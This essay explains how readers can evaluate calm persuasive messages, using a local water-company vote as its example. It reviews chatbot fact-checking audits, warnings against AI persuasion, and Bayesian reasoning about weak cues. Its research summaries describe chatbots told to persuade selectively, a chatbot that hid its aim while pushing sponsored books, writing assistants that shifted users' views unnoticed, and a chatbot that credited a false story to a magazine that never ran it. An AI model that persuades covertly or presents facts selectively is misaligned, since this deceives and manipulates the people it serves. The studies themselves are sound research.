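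A local campaign could do the same on a small scale. If it set up three news sites and published the figure about the four towns on each, the resident might find the figure three times and think she had confirmed it.

### Asking a chatbot

A chatbot with web access can do several of these steps at once, such as looking up a sender, comparing coverage and reading sources in other languages. Caulfield now prefers to start with a chatbot when he researches a subject outside his expertise.

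NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test NPR ran with NewsGuard in July. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). They put all 30 questions to six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and to four search engines. Three of the search engines also showed AI summaries above some results.

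On average, the chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. To count, an answer had to open by correcting the falsehood, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. The AI summaries did so less often, though still in most cases. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Bing's did not.

NPR also counted how often each tool failed to challenge a story at all. Chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results, and AI summaries failed more often. The comparison was generous to the search engines, which passed if even one relevant link on the first page didn't repeat the falsehood.

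The test's main limitation is that NewsGuard had already investigated every story, so there was good evidence against each of them. Nobody has fact-checked the water message. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, found in a working paper cited by NPR that AI tools make more mistakes when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Data voids therefore seem to affect chatbots as well as people.

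Other recent audits are less encouraging. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims in the news more than 28% of the time in January, down from 35% in August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a May 2026 study in which Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots and found a factual error in nearly 36% of their answers about elections. The Forum AI result is consistent with NPR's, because NPR judged the gist of each answer and didn't check every sentence. An answer can correctly reject a false story and still get a date or a number wrong.

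Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that the accuracy of six chatbots varied substantially between regions and was much lower when the question itself was flawed. So the resident has reason to ask "What happened to water bills in towns that sold their water companies?" instead of "Why do bills fall when towns sell?" Caulfield also recommends asking the chatbot to look at the evidence again after its first answer, which he says usually improves the answer.

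She should still open the sources. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited pages didn't support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries. A chatbot's answer may also put caveats where few people will see them. When asked about a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed it to a French magazine that had never published it. The answer mentioned a lack of official confirmation only in its sixth paragraph.

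### Whether models ignore bad sources

A wrong verdict from a chatbot can leave people worse off than no verdict. In the experiment by Danry and colleagues described earlier, an AI system's wrong verdicts made people believe false headlines more and true ones less.

In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) examined how models go wrong by trusting sources they should ignore. The researchers invented government agencies, crimes and disasters so that no model could already know the answers. GPT-4o then wrote documents about them in the style of encyclopedias, newspapers, internet forums, fan fiction and anonymous rants. In one example, an encyclopedia entry gave an agency's annual budget as $11 billion, while a short story put it at $9.5 billion.

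In the hardest task, a model got a question, one untrustworthy document that answered it, and 15 irrelevant pages. Its instructions were to ignore untrustworthy sources and to report when it couldn't answer. Every model repeated the bad information more than 35% of the time, and most did so almost every time. The models did much better when they also had a reliable document that contradicted the bad one. They could rank the sources correctly when prompted, but often didn't use that ranking in their answers.

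The models did worse with real news articles than with the invented documents. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest this was because the reliable and unreliable articles were written in similar styles. If so, the models were partly judging sources by their style, and a fake local newspaper written in sober prose could fool them for the same reason it fools people.

The models in that test date from mid-2025 or earlier, and reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, already did better than the rest. The NPR results suggest that current chatbots are better at rejecting bad sources when good ones exist. Those results don't show what happens when the only pages about a claim come from the people making it.

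Relying on a chatbot may not teach people to check claims themselves. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), 67 people used a chatbot to judge news over one month. They believed less misinformation with its help but became no better at spotting it alone.

### Choosing which claim to trace

At two minutes a claim, the resident would need 16 minutes to check a letter with eight claims. A chat with 37 claims would take more than an hour.

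Checking a few at random isn't very effective. If one claim in five is false, the chance of finding at least one false claim after checking *n* of them is roughly:

1 − 0.8ⁿ

For three claims, that is 49%. A letter may mislead without making any false claims, in which case good sources will confirm every figure the reader looks up.

It makes sense to start with the sender, because the answer affects how much to trust every claim in the letter. The fact-checkers needed about three and a half minutes to find out who was behind minimumwage.com. After that, the resident can choose a claim by asking how likely it is to be wrong or misleading, how likely it is that finding this out would change her vote, and how long it would take to check:

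value per minute = chance of a problem × chance that it changes the decision ÷ minutes needed

Her rough guesses for three of the letter's claims might look like this.

| Claim | Chance of a problem | Chance that it changes her vote | Minutes | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of water lost to leaks | 10% | 10% | 2 | 0.5% |
| Cost of replacing the pipes | 30% | 20% | 6 | 1% |
| Bills fell in four towns that sold | 40% | 60% | 6 | 4% |

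The exact numbers don't matter much. The leak figure is the quickest to check, but she would probably vote the same way if it were slightly wrong. The claim about bills is the main reason the letter gives for voting yes, so it is worth spending three times as long on.

When she traces that claim, she should look for a list of every town that sold its water company. If she only confirms that bills fell in four of them, she will miss the other nine. If she can't find a list or any independent figures, she can cross the claim out and see whether the rest of the letter still gives her a reason to vote yes.

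## Asking who wants to persuade you

In two experiments published in September 2026, a short warning before a chat with a persuasive model reduced the model's effect on people's political opinions by a quarter to a half, depending on how the reduction is calculated. The warning told people that someone may have instructed the model to persuade them and that it may present facts selectively. Vaguer notices about AI have had little or no effect. Telling people that a model was biased against their party also made them resist accurate arguments. Researchers don't appear to have tested a warning about persuasive intent on a written message like the resident's.

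If the resident looks up the group behind the water message and finds nothing, she can still ask who would gain from a yes vote and what that person would rather she didn't know.

### Why knowing the aim might help

Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, proposed that people gradually learn what persuaders want and which tactics they use, and draw on that knowledge when someone tries to persuade them. A shopper who recognises "only two left" as a sales tactic can give it less weight. She may still buy the item, since coping with persuasion, as the model describes it, doesn't always mean refusing.

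People can only use what they know about persuasion if something reminds them of it, and calm text gives them few reminders. *Vigilant Against Manipulation*, a study of how people respond to brands, found that people who focus on avoiding losses were more watchful than people who focus on gains, but not when a message gave no hint of manipulative intent. When the researchers made people suspicious, those focused on gains reacted much like those focused on losses, which is roughly what a warning is supposed to achieve.

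Psychologists have tested such warnings since the 1960s. In *Forewarned and Forearmed*, Wood and Quinn (2003) ran two meta-analyses of experiments in which people learned that a message opposing their views was coming, one on opinions measured before the message arrived and one on opinions measured afterwards. After receiving the message, people who had been warned resisted it more than those who hadn't. Before it arrived, however, warnings about subjects that mattered little to people moved them towards the message's position. Wood and Quinn's explanation is that people don't like to feel gullible, so they shift early and can tell themselves that nobody talked them into it.

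People who are warned of a message's subject and position can resist it by preparing counterarguments. If they know only that someone intends to persuade them, they can't prepare, but they may argue with the message as they read it or resent the attempt.

An earlier meta-analysis by Benoit, which Wood and Quinn cite, found an average correlation of 0.18 between getting a warning and resisting the message, across 12 studies. For two groups of equal size, a correlation *r* converts to Cohen's d as follows:

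d = 2*r* ÷ √(1 − *r*²) ≈ 0.37

If the scores follow a bell curve, about 64% of people who were warned resisted more than the average person who wasn't. That is a useful effect, but the experiments are old and used human persuaders. Wood and Quinn also included only studies in which people expected the message within 15 minutes of the warning.

### A warning before a chat

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested this idea for language models with 3,208 Americans. In four sentences, they told people that models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can have motives beyond giving accurate information, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and "may present information in a biased or selective way". The last point nearly describes paltering.

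Each participant gave an opinion on a 0–100 scale, had at least three exchanges with a model instructed to change that opinion, and then gave their opinion again. A randomly chosen group read the warning first. The model argued against each person's starting opinion, unless it was between 40 and 60, in which case the direction was random.

In Study 1, people discussed housing with GPT-4.1. The outcome combined their answers to four questions about housing policy with their choice of which of two charities should get $100. In Study 2, people discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. Some people in Study 2 got a more specific version, which added that the model had instructions to make them agree (or disagree) with a particular statement.

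| Comparison with no warning | Change in persuasion (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: general warning (1,992 people in the study) | −1.81 | −2.89 to −0.74 |
| Study 2: general warning (1,216 people in the study) | −3.23 | −6.51 to 0.04 |
| Study 2: general warning plus the direction | −3.50 | −6.93 to −0.06 |
| Both studies pooled | −2.06 | −3.40 to −0.73 |

Naming the direction made no detectable difference, perhaps because people could tell from the model's first reply which side it was arguing. The comparison is rough, though, and can't rule out a difference of 2 or 3 points.

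Study 1 also randomly varied whether the model used factual or emotional appeals, which is the comparison that matters most for calm text. Orchinik and Rand show the two effects only in a chart, without numbers. They report that the warning's effect varied no more across topics, strategies and versions than chance would produce (p = 0.97), so there is no sign that it failed against factual appeals. But 30 of the 32 estimates in that test came from Study 2, so it could easily have missed a difference between the two from Study 1.

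People who read the warning didn't lose much trust in AI generally. On a 0–100 scale, their trust fell 0.83 points more than the control group's, with an interval from 2.35 points more to 0.69 points less.

### A quarter or a half

Orchinik and Rand's headline figure is a 48.1% reduction in persuasion, with an interval from 36.8% to 59.5%. Without a warning, people moved an average of 8.42 points in the model's direction. A 48.1% reduction would be about 4 points, but the pooled drop was 2.06 points, or 24%.

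The three figures don't match because they are separate averages, and each one weights the same comparisons differently. Suppose a model moves people 4 points in one study and 13 in another, and a warning reduces those shifts by 2 and 6 points. The warning removes about half of the shift in each study, and the average shift without it is 8.5 points. But if the average drop gives the first study nine times the weight because it is more precise, that drop is only 2.4 points, or 28% of 8.5.

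Something similar probably happened here. Study 1's margin of error was about a third of Study 2's, so it would get about nine times the weight in an average of the drops in points. The two studies probably counted more equally in the average shift without a warning (8.42), because those shifts varied so much that the interval runs from 0.50 to 16.34.

The percentage may also be too high. Study 2 had only about 27 people per group for each topic, so chance could change a group's average by several points. Suppose the true shift is 8 points without a warning and 4 with one, so the warning removes 50% of the persuasion. If the group without a warning happens to move 12 points, the warning seems to remove 67%. If that group moves 4 points, the warning seems to remove none. The usual formula for the margin of error makes the first result look much more precise and gives it about 16 times the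 weight of the second, so the average comes out above 50%.

This may be why the percentage looks so certain. It is 8.3 standard errors from zero, while the pooled drop in points is only 3.0 standard errors from zero, and neither study's result exceeded 3.3 on its own.

However, the warning may have removed a larger share of the real persuasion than the results suggest. The experiments had no group that skipped the persuasion, and people who give an extreme answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time anyway. Some of the 8.42 points may have come from this drift, which no warning could prevent.

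It seems fairly safe to say that the warning worked, but much less safe to say that it halved persuasion. If it worked equally well on static messages such as letters, one that would have moved readers by 6 points might move them by 3 to 4.5.

### Notices that did less

An AI label, as Gallegos and colleagues found, barely changes how far a message moves people. Several other notices have also done poorly.

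In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans chat with GPT-4.1, the model used in Orchinik and Rand's first study. Each person held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, and the researchers told the model to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Before chatting, one group read that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts and are "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth".

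That notice had almost no effect. In the control group, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a 0–4 scale. The study's preprint, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, estimates the notice's effect at 0.026 points, with a standard error of 0.089. At the upper end of the 95% interval, the notice would have reduced persuasion by about 17%.

Two other groups learned that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. This alone reduced persuasion by 23%. The reduction was 28% when the notice also described the political donations and remarks of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and included a photo of him beside a politician from that party.

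In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether people are less likely to choose sponsored products when warned that a chatbot will promote them. Participants chose an e-book with a chatbot's help, and the researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When the chatbot merely listed sponsored books first, 26.8% of people chose one. When it had instructions to persuade, 61.2% did. A third group knew in advance that the chatbot would promote some books and saw "Sponsored" labels next to them, and 55.5% still chose one. The warning and labels removed about 17% of the increase from persuasion. Even that reduction could be chance, and the comparison is less reliable because the researchers recruited the third group a few weeks after the others.

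Writing help seems even harder to guard against. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments with 2,582 people in which an assistant suggested slanted ways to finish their sentences. Their opinions moved towards the assistant's position, and warnings before or after the task made no difference. Most participants thought the assistant was reasonable and balanced, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

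| Study | What people learned | Setting | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | An AI wrote the message | Static message | None detectable |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | AI may be biased | Dialogue | None detectable |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | The model leans towards the other party | Dialogue | 23–28% |
| Orchinik and Rand | The model may have instructions to persuade and may select facts | Dialogue | 24–48% |
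| Salvi and colleagues | The chatbot will promote some books | Shopping dialogue | About 17% (could be chance) |
| *Biased AI Writing Assistants* | The assistant is biased | Sentence completion | None detectable |

### Why the results differ

The wording of the notice probably matters. "An AI wrote this" gives readers no reason to think the facts are one-sided, whereas Orchinik and Rand's warning gave them a motive and a method to watch for. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, found that people doing a medical task followed fewer of an AI's wrong suggestions when the researchers used the same number to stress its risk of error rather than its accuracy.

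The format may matter too, because in a dialogue a suspicious person can object, ask for the other side or demand a source. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people who got the stronger partisan warning wrote more, argued more and showed little sign of losing interest. But dialogue can't be the whole explanation, since the general notice about bias failed in dialogue, and the older forewarning experiments mostly used messages instead of conversations.

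Another possibility is that warnings mainly help people defend opinions they already have. Orchinik and Rand's models usually argued against the person's own view on a contested political question. Gallegos and colleagues chose subjects few people had firm views on, and hardly anyone starts browsing with a firm view about which e-book to choose. Wood and Quinn's finding that people resist most when a subject matters to them fits this pattern. The writing assistant doesn't, because its subjects included important public issues, but people writing their own sentences may not have felt that anyone was persuading them.

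If this explanation is right, a warning would help a resident who already opposes the sale of the water company more than one who has never thought about who should own it.

Some of the effect could also come from people guessing what the researchers wanted. Anyone who reads that a model may manipulate them and then reports their opinion again can work out which answer makes them look sensible. Study 1's donation question makes this less likely for part of the outcome, but Orchinik and Rand combined its answers with the others.

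Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same warning to people with and without a settled opinion. They would then present the same argument, once as a letter and once as a chat.

### Teaching people how models work

A longer lesson might help people recognise persuasion without a reminder each time. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents a 15-minute tutorial in which people play a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate sample answers, and then pick which of two answers would score higher. They also see examples of manipulation and write persuasive messages themselves.

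Of the 274 American participants, 141 took the tutorial and 133 watched a video about the history of AI. Each then used one of three chatbots. One asked for donations to Save the Children, another asked for money without naming a cause, and the third helped people book a hotel but favoured certain "featured" hotels. The money was imaginary, though the researchers asked people to treat it as real.

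The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower after the tutorial (odds ratio 0.58, interval 0.35 to 0.96). That is not the same as 42% fewer people. Odds are the share of people persuaded divided by the share not persuaded:

odds = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

In the control group, 32.4% of people paid the chatbot that gave no cause, so the odds were about 0.48. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 0.58 gives 0.28, or 22% of people. The interval for that share runs from 14% to 32%, and 32% would mean almost no benefit.

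Fan and colleagues couldn't establish why the tutorial worked. It raised people's scores for understanding AI, but people with higher scores were no harder to persuade, and trust in AI fell about equally in both groups. Most of the effect may have come from the examples of manipulation, in which case the tutorial was partly a form of prebunking.

The tutorial made both chatbots less persuasive, the one asking for a children's charity and the one that simply wanted money. Among those who gave, people who took the tutorial gave more to the charity on average ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the other chatbot ($43.18 against $60.82). Fan and colleagues see this as a hint of discernment, but the groups of givers were small and the money wasn't real.

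A shorter lesson made people more doubtful without making them better at telling real news from fake. In *Echoes of Doubt* (2025), Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues tested two-minute videos on 897 Canadians in November 2023. One group watched how ChatGPT and an image generator could produce a fake news story about Vladimir Putin, another watched the same tools make a poem and a picture, and a control group watched no video. Everyone then judged whether the events in eight news items had happened. Four items were real, and the researchers had made the other four with AI. Each item had a headline and a picture, so the test wasn't purely about text.

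| Group | d' | c |
|---|---|---|
| No video | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| Disinformation video | 0.14 | −0.22 |

People who watched the disinformation video had 16% higher odds of calling an item fake, which would turn a 50% chance into about 54%. The effect was about the same for real and fake news, and people's ability to tell them apart stayed close to zero. The evidence for a shift in response bias isn't strong, since the difference in *c*, the measure of that bias, could on its own be due to chance. The video gave people a reason for doubt but no advice on how to spot a fake.

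### When the persuader is right

Orchinik and Rand used models to argue questions that have reasonable arguments on both sides. Their experiments therefore show that people who were warned changed their views less, but not whether they became more discerning.

DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment gives some idea of the harm a warning can do, because their model was instructed to tell the truth and correct mistakes. Among people who began with a strong mistaken belief, 34.4% gave it up entirely after an ordinary chat, compared with 22.1% after the stronger partisan warning. That warning also slightly lowered trust in AI chatbots and made people less willing to use one to challenge their opinions again. An intent warning could do less harm, since it differs from an accusation of party bias. Some of the economists' positions are also debatable, so disagreeing with them is not always a plain factual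 error.

Suppose a warning removes the same share *r* of persuasion from every chat, honest or misleading, and every chat would otherwise move people by *s* points. If *q* is the share of chats that mislead, and a point in the wrong direction does as much harm as a point in the right direction does good, the average benefit per chat is:

*r* × *s* × *q* − *r* × *s* × (1 − *q*) = *r* × *s* × (2*q* − 1)

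The warning helps only if more than half of the chats mislead, or more than a quarter if a misleading point does three times as much harm as a sound point does good. A stronger warning has a larger *r*, which increases whatever benefit or harm the warning does. So it makes sense to put intent warnings where persuasion is likely to mislead, such as chats run by an unidentified campaign, rather than in front of every conversation with a model.

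Other efforts to protect people have run into this problem. Tulin and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, which found that some of the most widely used measures against misinformation reduce false beliefs but also increase scepticism. That scepticism can extend to reliable news. Results were also mixed for the tips and training described earlier.

In a fairly simple experiment that is still missing, researchers would warn half of the participants that the model was meant to persuade them. Half of each group would then chat with a model that used accurate, fairly chosen facts, and the other half with one that used true statements to mislead. If the warning reduced the misleading model's effect much more than the fair model's, it would be helping people tell fair persuasion from misleading persuasion.

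General doubt may do less harm if it leads people to look things up. Tulin and colleagues suggest that scepticism could be healthy when it comes from wanting to be accurate and encourages people to check. A resident who gets a warning letter might ignore good advice by binning it, when searching for the full list of towns would take ten minutes.

### When warnings become routine

People in Orchinik and Rand's experiments saw one warning shortly before one chat and gave their opinions right afterwards. If chat services adopted the warning, people might see the same four sentences every day.

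People might stop noticing disclosure labels, as many have with cookie notices. In Salvi and colleagues' study, shoppers had "Sponsored" labels in front of them throughout, yet most didn't identify which books the chatbot had promoted. The researchers suspect the shoppers registered the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments.

Alternatively, people might keep noticing and trust everything a little less. Even Tulin and colleagues' control group, who watched no video, leaned slightly towards calling news fake, though this could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that years of public warnings about misinformation and AI may have contributed, but a single experiment can't test this.

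A warning on every chat would also be useless as a cue, because it wouldn't help people judge when to be careful. It could still work as general education.

### Who would issue the warning

In the experiments, the researchers wrote both the persuader's instructions and the warning. A covert persuader has no reason to warn anyone. A campaign could instruct the chatbot on its website to argue for the sale and to hide that it is doing so.

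Salvi and colleagues tested that kind of instruction. When the chatbot had to conceal its aim, it became less persuasive, but 40.7% of people still chose a sponsored book, compared with 26.8% when the chatbot only listed sponsored books first. Only 14.6% reported any bias. Overselling was mostly unnecessary. Across the persuasive versions, sponsored books did best when the chatbot was cautious about the alternatives or described them briefly and flatly. A reader looking for hype would miss this, because the chatbot persuades by describing the other books with little enthusiasm.

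The company that supplies the model could show a general notice whatever the campaign's instructions were, but this wouldn't help if the campaign ran a freely available model on its own computers. Salvi and colleagues suggest going further by independently auditing chatbots' hidden instructions and separating recommendations from selling. Those measures would put less of the burden on the user, but someone would have to enforce them, and none would cover text that a campaign copies from a chatbot into a letter.

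Nobody will attach a warning to the water message, so the resident has to supply her own. She already knows that it is meant to persuade her, because it recommends a yes vote. She may not have considered that the writer probably chose which towns to mention. Orchinik and Rand's warning covered both the intent to persuade and the selection of facts. Only the second would be new to her, and their experiments can't show which part of the warning worked.

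She also shouldn't treat a motive as proof of manipulation. Nearly everyone who writes to residents before a vote wants a particular result, including the neighbour with the angry note. A water company worker who opposes the sale may fear for his job and still have the right figures. The motive is most useful for predicting what a writer would leave out. Supporters of the sale have no reason to mention towns where bills rose, so she can ask them about those towns, and ask opponents about towns where bills fell.

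## Running the checks in order on one calm message

A reader with ten minutes to check a calm message should spend very little of that time on its wording. Spelling and tone take seconds to check, but the results are much the same for honest and dishonest messages. Looking up the sender and asking what the figures leave out take longer, but can help her tell the difference. She can't do that for everything she reads, so she also has to decide which messages to check and when to stop.

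### Every check on the hospital leaflet

The invented leaflet described earlier truthfully reports that 64% of a city's hospital patients had received the vaccine, but leaves out that 90% of the city's residents had too. Suppose it is neatly written and signed by an unfamiliar health group. The times below are rough guesses.

| Check | What the reader sees | What she learns | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
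| Spelling | No mistakes | Nothing | Seconds |
| Machine authorship | A detector's score | How someone wrote it, not whether it is honest | 1 minute |
| Tone | Even and polite | Nothing | Seconds |
| Known tricks | No insults, scapegoats or false choices | Very little | 30 seconds |
| Extreme claims | A figure that may or may not surprise her | Depends on what she already believes | Seconds |
| Facts and reasoning | 140 patients, but no count of vaccinated people in the city | What is missing | 1 minute |
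| Motive | An invitation to doubt the vaccine | What the writer would leave out | 1 minute |
| Sender | The group's record, if it has one | Possibly an interest in the matter | 3 minutes |
| Main claim | The hospital's figures and the city's vaccination rate | That the conclusion doesn't follow | 5 minutes |

The first five checks take about two minutes and may give her no reason for doubt. The check for extreme claims works worst for the people most inclined to believe the leaflet, since someone who already distrusts the vaccine won't find 64% surprising.

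Knowing whether a machine wrote the leaflet would probably not protect her either. In an experiment in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, people relied on a misleading article about as much when an AI was named as its source as when a human was, though the evidence for no difference was weak.

The order of the later checks matters. If she goes straight to the hospital's figures, she will find 90 vaccinated patients out of 140, just as the leaflet says, and may conclude that its argument is sound. She will look for the city's vaccination rate only if she has already asked "out of how many?" Once she has that rate, she can reject the argument without knowing whether the group meant to mislead anyone.

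### How much a flag should change her mind

Most checks are less conclusive and only make manipulation more or less likely. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, gives the size of the change:

odds after = odds before × (share of manipulative texts flagged ÷ share of honest texts flagged)

Suppose 5 in every 100 texts are manipulative, so the odds that a text is manipulative are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. This rate and the figures for the checks below are invented.

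A tone check flags 60% of manipulative texts and 20% of honest ones. A flag therefore triples the odds of manipulation, to about 0.16, which is a chance of about 14%. Counting texts gives the same answer, because the check flags 3 of the 5 manipulative texts and 19 of the 95 honest ones, so 3 of the 22 flagged texts are manipulative.

If manipulators switch to calm wording and the check flags only 20% of their texts, it flags one manipulative text and the same 19 honest ones. A flagged text then has a 5% chance of being manipulative, the same as a text that hasn't been checked.

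A source check that flags 70% of manipulative texts and 10% of honest ones has a ratio of 7, so a flag raises the chance that a text is manipulative from 5% to 27%. Even with a check this good, a flagged text is still more likely to be honest, because honest texts are much more common.

Validity is a difference in percentage points, so two cues with the same validity can have very different ratios. A cue that appears in 60% of manipulative texts and 50% of honest ones has a validity of 10 points, and so does one that appears in 11% and 1%. The first has a ratio of 1.2 and the second a ratio of 11, so the rarer cue is far stronger evidence when it appears.

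When a cue is useless, people may respond by doubting everything. In a Colombian experiment reported in *Critical thinking and misinformation vulnerability*, the true and false news had a similar tone, and a video meant to encourage critical thinking made people more sceptical of both. The researchers welcome this because doubt might lead people to investigate.

### How common manipulation is

The starting figure of 5% is a reasonable guess for news. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, collected estimates of how much of people's online news comes from sources that regularly publish misinformation. These ranged from 0.1% in the UK to 6% in the US and excluded group chats and individuals' own posts.

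Social media can be much worse. For Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), professional fact-checkers judged posts from October 2025 in four countries. They found false or misleading claims in about 25% of the sample on TikTok, 15% on Facebook, 11% on X and 1% on LinkedIn. The samples favoured widely viewed posts and covered only five subjects prone to misinformation, such as health and migration, so an ordinary feed probably contains less. The figures also include video as well as text.

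The table applies the invented checks to three starting points.

| Manipulative texts beforehand | After a tone flag, when tone still works | After a tone flag, when manipulators write calmly | After a source flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 1% | 7% |
| 5% | 14% | 5% | 27% |
| 25% | 50% | 25% | 70% |

The right starting point also depends on the reader. In *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) used data on all active US adults on the two platforms. They found that the average user saw relatively little from sources that repeatedly published misinformation, but that exposure was highly concentrated. Nobody has measured how many letters about local votes are manipulative, so the resident with the water message has to guess at a starting point.

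When manipulation is rare, the harm from even a little extra doubt about honest texts can outweigh the benefit of rejecting manipulative ones. In a simple model by Acerbi and colleagues, people accept 60% of reliable news and 30% of misinformation, and 5% of news is misinformation. Out of 100 items, a reader accepts 57 reliable ones and 1.5 misleading ones. If she learns to reject all misinformation but accepts only 58% of reliable news, she avoids 1.5 misleading items but loses 1.9 reliable ones.

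This arithmetic gives every item equal weight, though one letter that decides a vote may matter more than a hundred others. Acerbi and colleagues reply that a reliable item could offset the harm of each misleading one. That doesn't help the resident much if no correction reaches her before the vote.

### When passing a check misleads

A text that passes a check also changes the odds:

odds after passing = odds before × (share of manipulative texts that pass ÷ share of honest texts that pass)

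When the tone check still worked, 40% of manipulative texts and 80% of honest ones passed it. Passing halved the odds of manipulation, lowering the chance from 5% to 2.6%, so a calm tone was mild evidence of honesty. Once manipulators write calmly, 80% of both kinds pass, and the chance stays at 5%. A reader who still treats a calm tone as evidence of honesty will think the risk has halved when it hasn't changed.

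That mistake matters most when it stops her from running a better check. Suppose she gets 1,000 texts, 50 of them manipulative, and the source check works equally well on calm and heated ones. If she looked up every sender, she would catch 35 of the 50. If she looked up only the senders whose tone bothered her, she would check 10 of the manipulative texts and catch 7. A reader who would otherwise look up every sender therefore does worse with the tone check than without it.

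She saves a lot of time by looking up 200 senders instead of 1,000, but she would also catch about seven manipulative texts by picking 200 at random. If manipulators become calmer than honest writers, so that the tone check flags only 10% of their texts, she does worse than random. She then looks up 195 senders and catches three or four manipulative texts, while picking 195 at random would catch about seven.

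Passing the source check is better evidence. It lowers the chance of manipulation from 5% to 1.7%, because only 30% of manipulative texts pass, compared with 90% of honest ones. But finding no record of the sender doesn't count as passing, and it leaves the chance at about 5%.

People may also get used to texts being mostly honest. In experiments reported in *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation*, people saw feeds of mostly true or mostly false headlines. They made more mistakes, and faster ones, on whichever kind was rarer. Someone who rarely gets a manipulative letter may therefore be quick to accept one when it comes.

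### Checks that share a cause

Several small signs can seem like strong evidence when combined. Suppose a message has bad spelling, an angry tone and a messy layout, and each sign has a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the three ratios gives 27, which would raise the chance of manipulation from 5% to 59%.

That is correct only if each sign occurs independently of the others, both among honest texts and among manipulative ones. If all three come from one careless writer and always appear together, the later signs add no information, and the chance is still 14%.

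The same error can make a calm message seem much safer than it is. If passing each check halved the odds, three passes would seem to cut the chance of manipulation from 5% to under 1%. But a single request to a language model can produce correct spelling, a polite tone and a tidy layout, so the three passes should count as one. If manipulators and honest writers both use models, she can learn nothing even from that one.

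Real checks usually overlap only in part. The ratio for a further check should then come from the texts that got the same result on the earlier one:

extra ratio = share flagged among manipulative texts already flagged ÷ share flagged among honest texts already flagged

No study of calm machine-written text appears to have measured these shares. A reader can still ask what could have produced both results. The writer controls the spelling and tone, but usually not the newspaper coverage, unless it repeats the sender's press release.

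### Deciding what to ignore

Even the useful checks are too slow to run on everything. Kozyreva, Wineburg and colleagues (2022), in *Critical Ignoring as a Core Competence for Digital Citizens*, propose critical ignoring, which means choosing what to ignore and where to spend limited attention. They recommend three habits:

- self-nudging, or removing temptations from one's surroundings, for example by turning off notifications
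- lateral reading, to find out whether a source deserves attention before reading it closely
- refusing to argue with trolls, who want the attention.

Hertwig, Kozyreva and colleagues (2023) add in *‘Critical Ignoring’ May Be Just as Vital as Critical Thinking* that a reader who carefully analyses a worthless source has already given its owner the attention he wanted.

Researchers don't appear to have published a trial of the three habits together. Lateral reading has the best evidence, from the courses described earlier. For self-nudging, the nearest large test may be an experiment by Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues, in which platforms showed consenting users about 70% less content from untrustworthy sources for several months around the 2020 US election. The reduction had no measurable effect on many outcomes, even among people who had previously seen a lot of this content. But the platforms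 made the change, and people who choose to redesign their own feeds might respond differently.

*Moving Beyond Willpower* also recommends redesigning what one sees, but this would do little about a letter that comes through the door.

Some popular versions of the advice also bring back the weak cues. The Week's *Critical ignoring* suggests a quick check for signs such as polarising content, scapegoats and appeals to common sense instead of facts. The hospital leaflet contains none of these signs and gives figures.

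A reader who checked only the messages that annoyed her would do no better, and would mostly check claims from her political opponents. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, people were more sceptical of news that went against their politics but no better at telling whether it was true.

It makes more sense for the resident to choose which messages to check by whether she will act on them or pass them on. She can leave the others unread, or read them without deciding whether they are true. She spends ten minutes on the water message because she has a vote next week.

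The routine also has to be short enough to remember. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), researchers interviewed 25 people after a workplace phishing exercise. Most recalled seeing the training page that appeared after a mistake, but almost none had read it. They came away with the reminder to be careful. Uppsala University's *Source criticism in school requires more than isolated interventions* (2025) reports that short lessons had no long-term effect on students' ability to tell credible from misleading news.

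*Citizens Versus the Internet* argues that different online problems need different tools, which is a reason to use a separate order for each situation.

### A post in a feed

1. Ask whether you would act on the post or share it. If not, scroll on.
2. Before sharing it, ask whether it is accurate.
3. If you still want to share it, look up who posted it and what independent sources report about the main claim.

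The search can stop after about three minutes. If the reader has found no independent support by then, it is better not to share the post and to treat the claim as unknown instead of false.

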